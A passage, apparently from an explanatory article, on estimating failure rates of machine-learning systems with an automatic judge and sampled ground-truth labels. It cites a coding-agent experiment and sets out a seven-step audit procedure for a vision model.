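The experiment used records of coding agents, not images, with 538 categories of failure. The goal was to bring the chance that the next session would show a new category below 10%. Labelling every session took 3,045 ground-truth labels on average. A prediction-powered version, which used a cheap automatic judge and checked a random share of its verdicts, needed 896 labels but had to run 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. The ground-truth labels also came from a language model rather than people. Running more sessions to save labels could suit vision testing, where running a network on another image usually costs far less than labelling one.

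The guarantee requires every real failure to have some chance of being checked against ground truth, including failures that the automatic judge passes. It can also hold when the inputs in use differ from those in testing, if the tester knows how much more or less common each kind of input will be. Li and colleagues note that the bound ignores how severe a failure is, so a rare but disastrous one can go undetected.

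### A testing procedure

A tester who has a large unlabelled set and can afford several hundred labels could proceed as follows:

1. **Define failure and choose the checks.** Decide, for example, how low the IoU must be before a mask counts as wrong. Choose metamorphic relations that fit the task, and have people inspect some transformed images to confirm that the expected answer is still right.
2. **Set the thresholds.** Label a random sample of images from the place where the system will work. Choose the thresholds on this sample, then fix them before looking at any new labels.
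3. **Run the surrogate on the whole set.** Record how many images it flags and passes. Leave out the images used to set the thresholds.
4. **Audit both groups.** Label random samples of flagged and passed images without showing annotators the model's answer or the surrogate's verdict. Three hundred passes are a reasonable start, but measuring the detection rate closely may take more than a thousand.
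5. **Estimate the error rate.** Weight each labelled image by the number of images it represents. For prediction-powered estimation, use a uniform random sample or apply the same weights to the correction.
6. **Report misses and false alarms.** Give the raw counts in all four cells (flagged or passed, wrong or correct) and the sample sizes, with confidence intervals for the detection rate, false-alarm rate and overall error rate. State how the sample was drawn and when the tester decided to stop.
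7. **Repeat the audit after a shift.** A new camera, season, location or version of the network calls for new labels from both groups. Audit a small random sample of passes at regular intervals as well, since the flagged share can stay almost constant while the error rate doubles.
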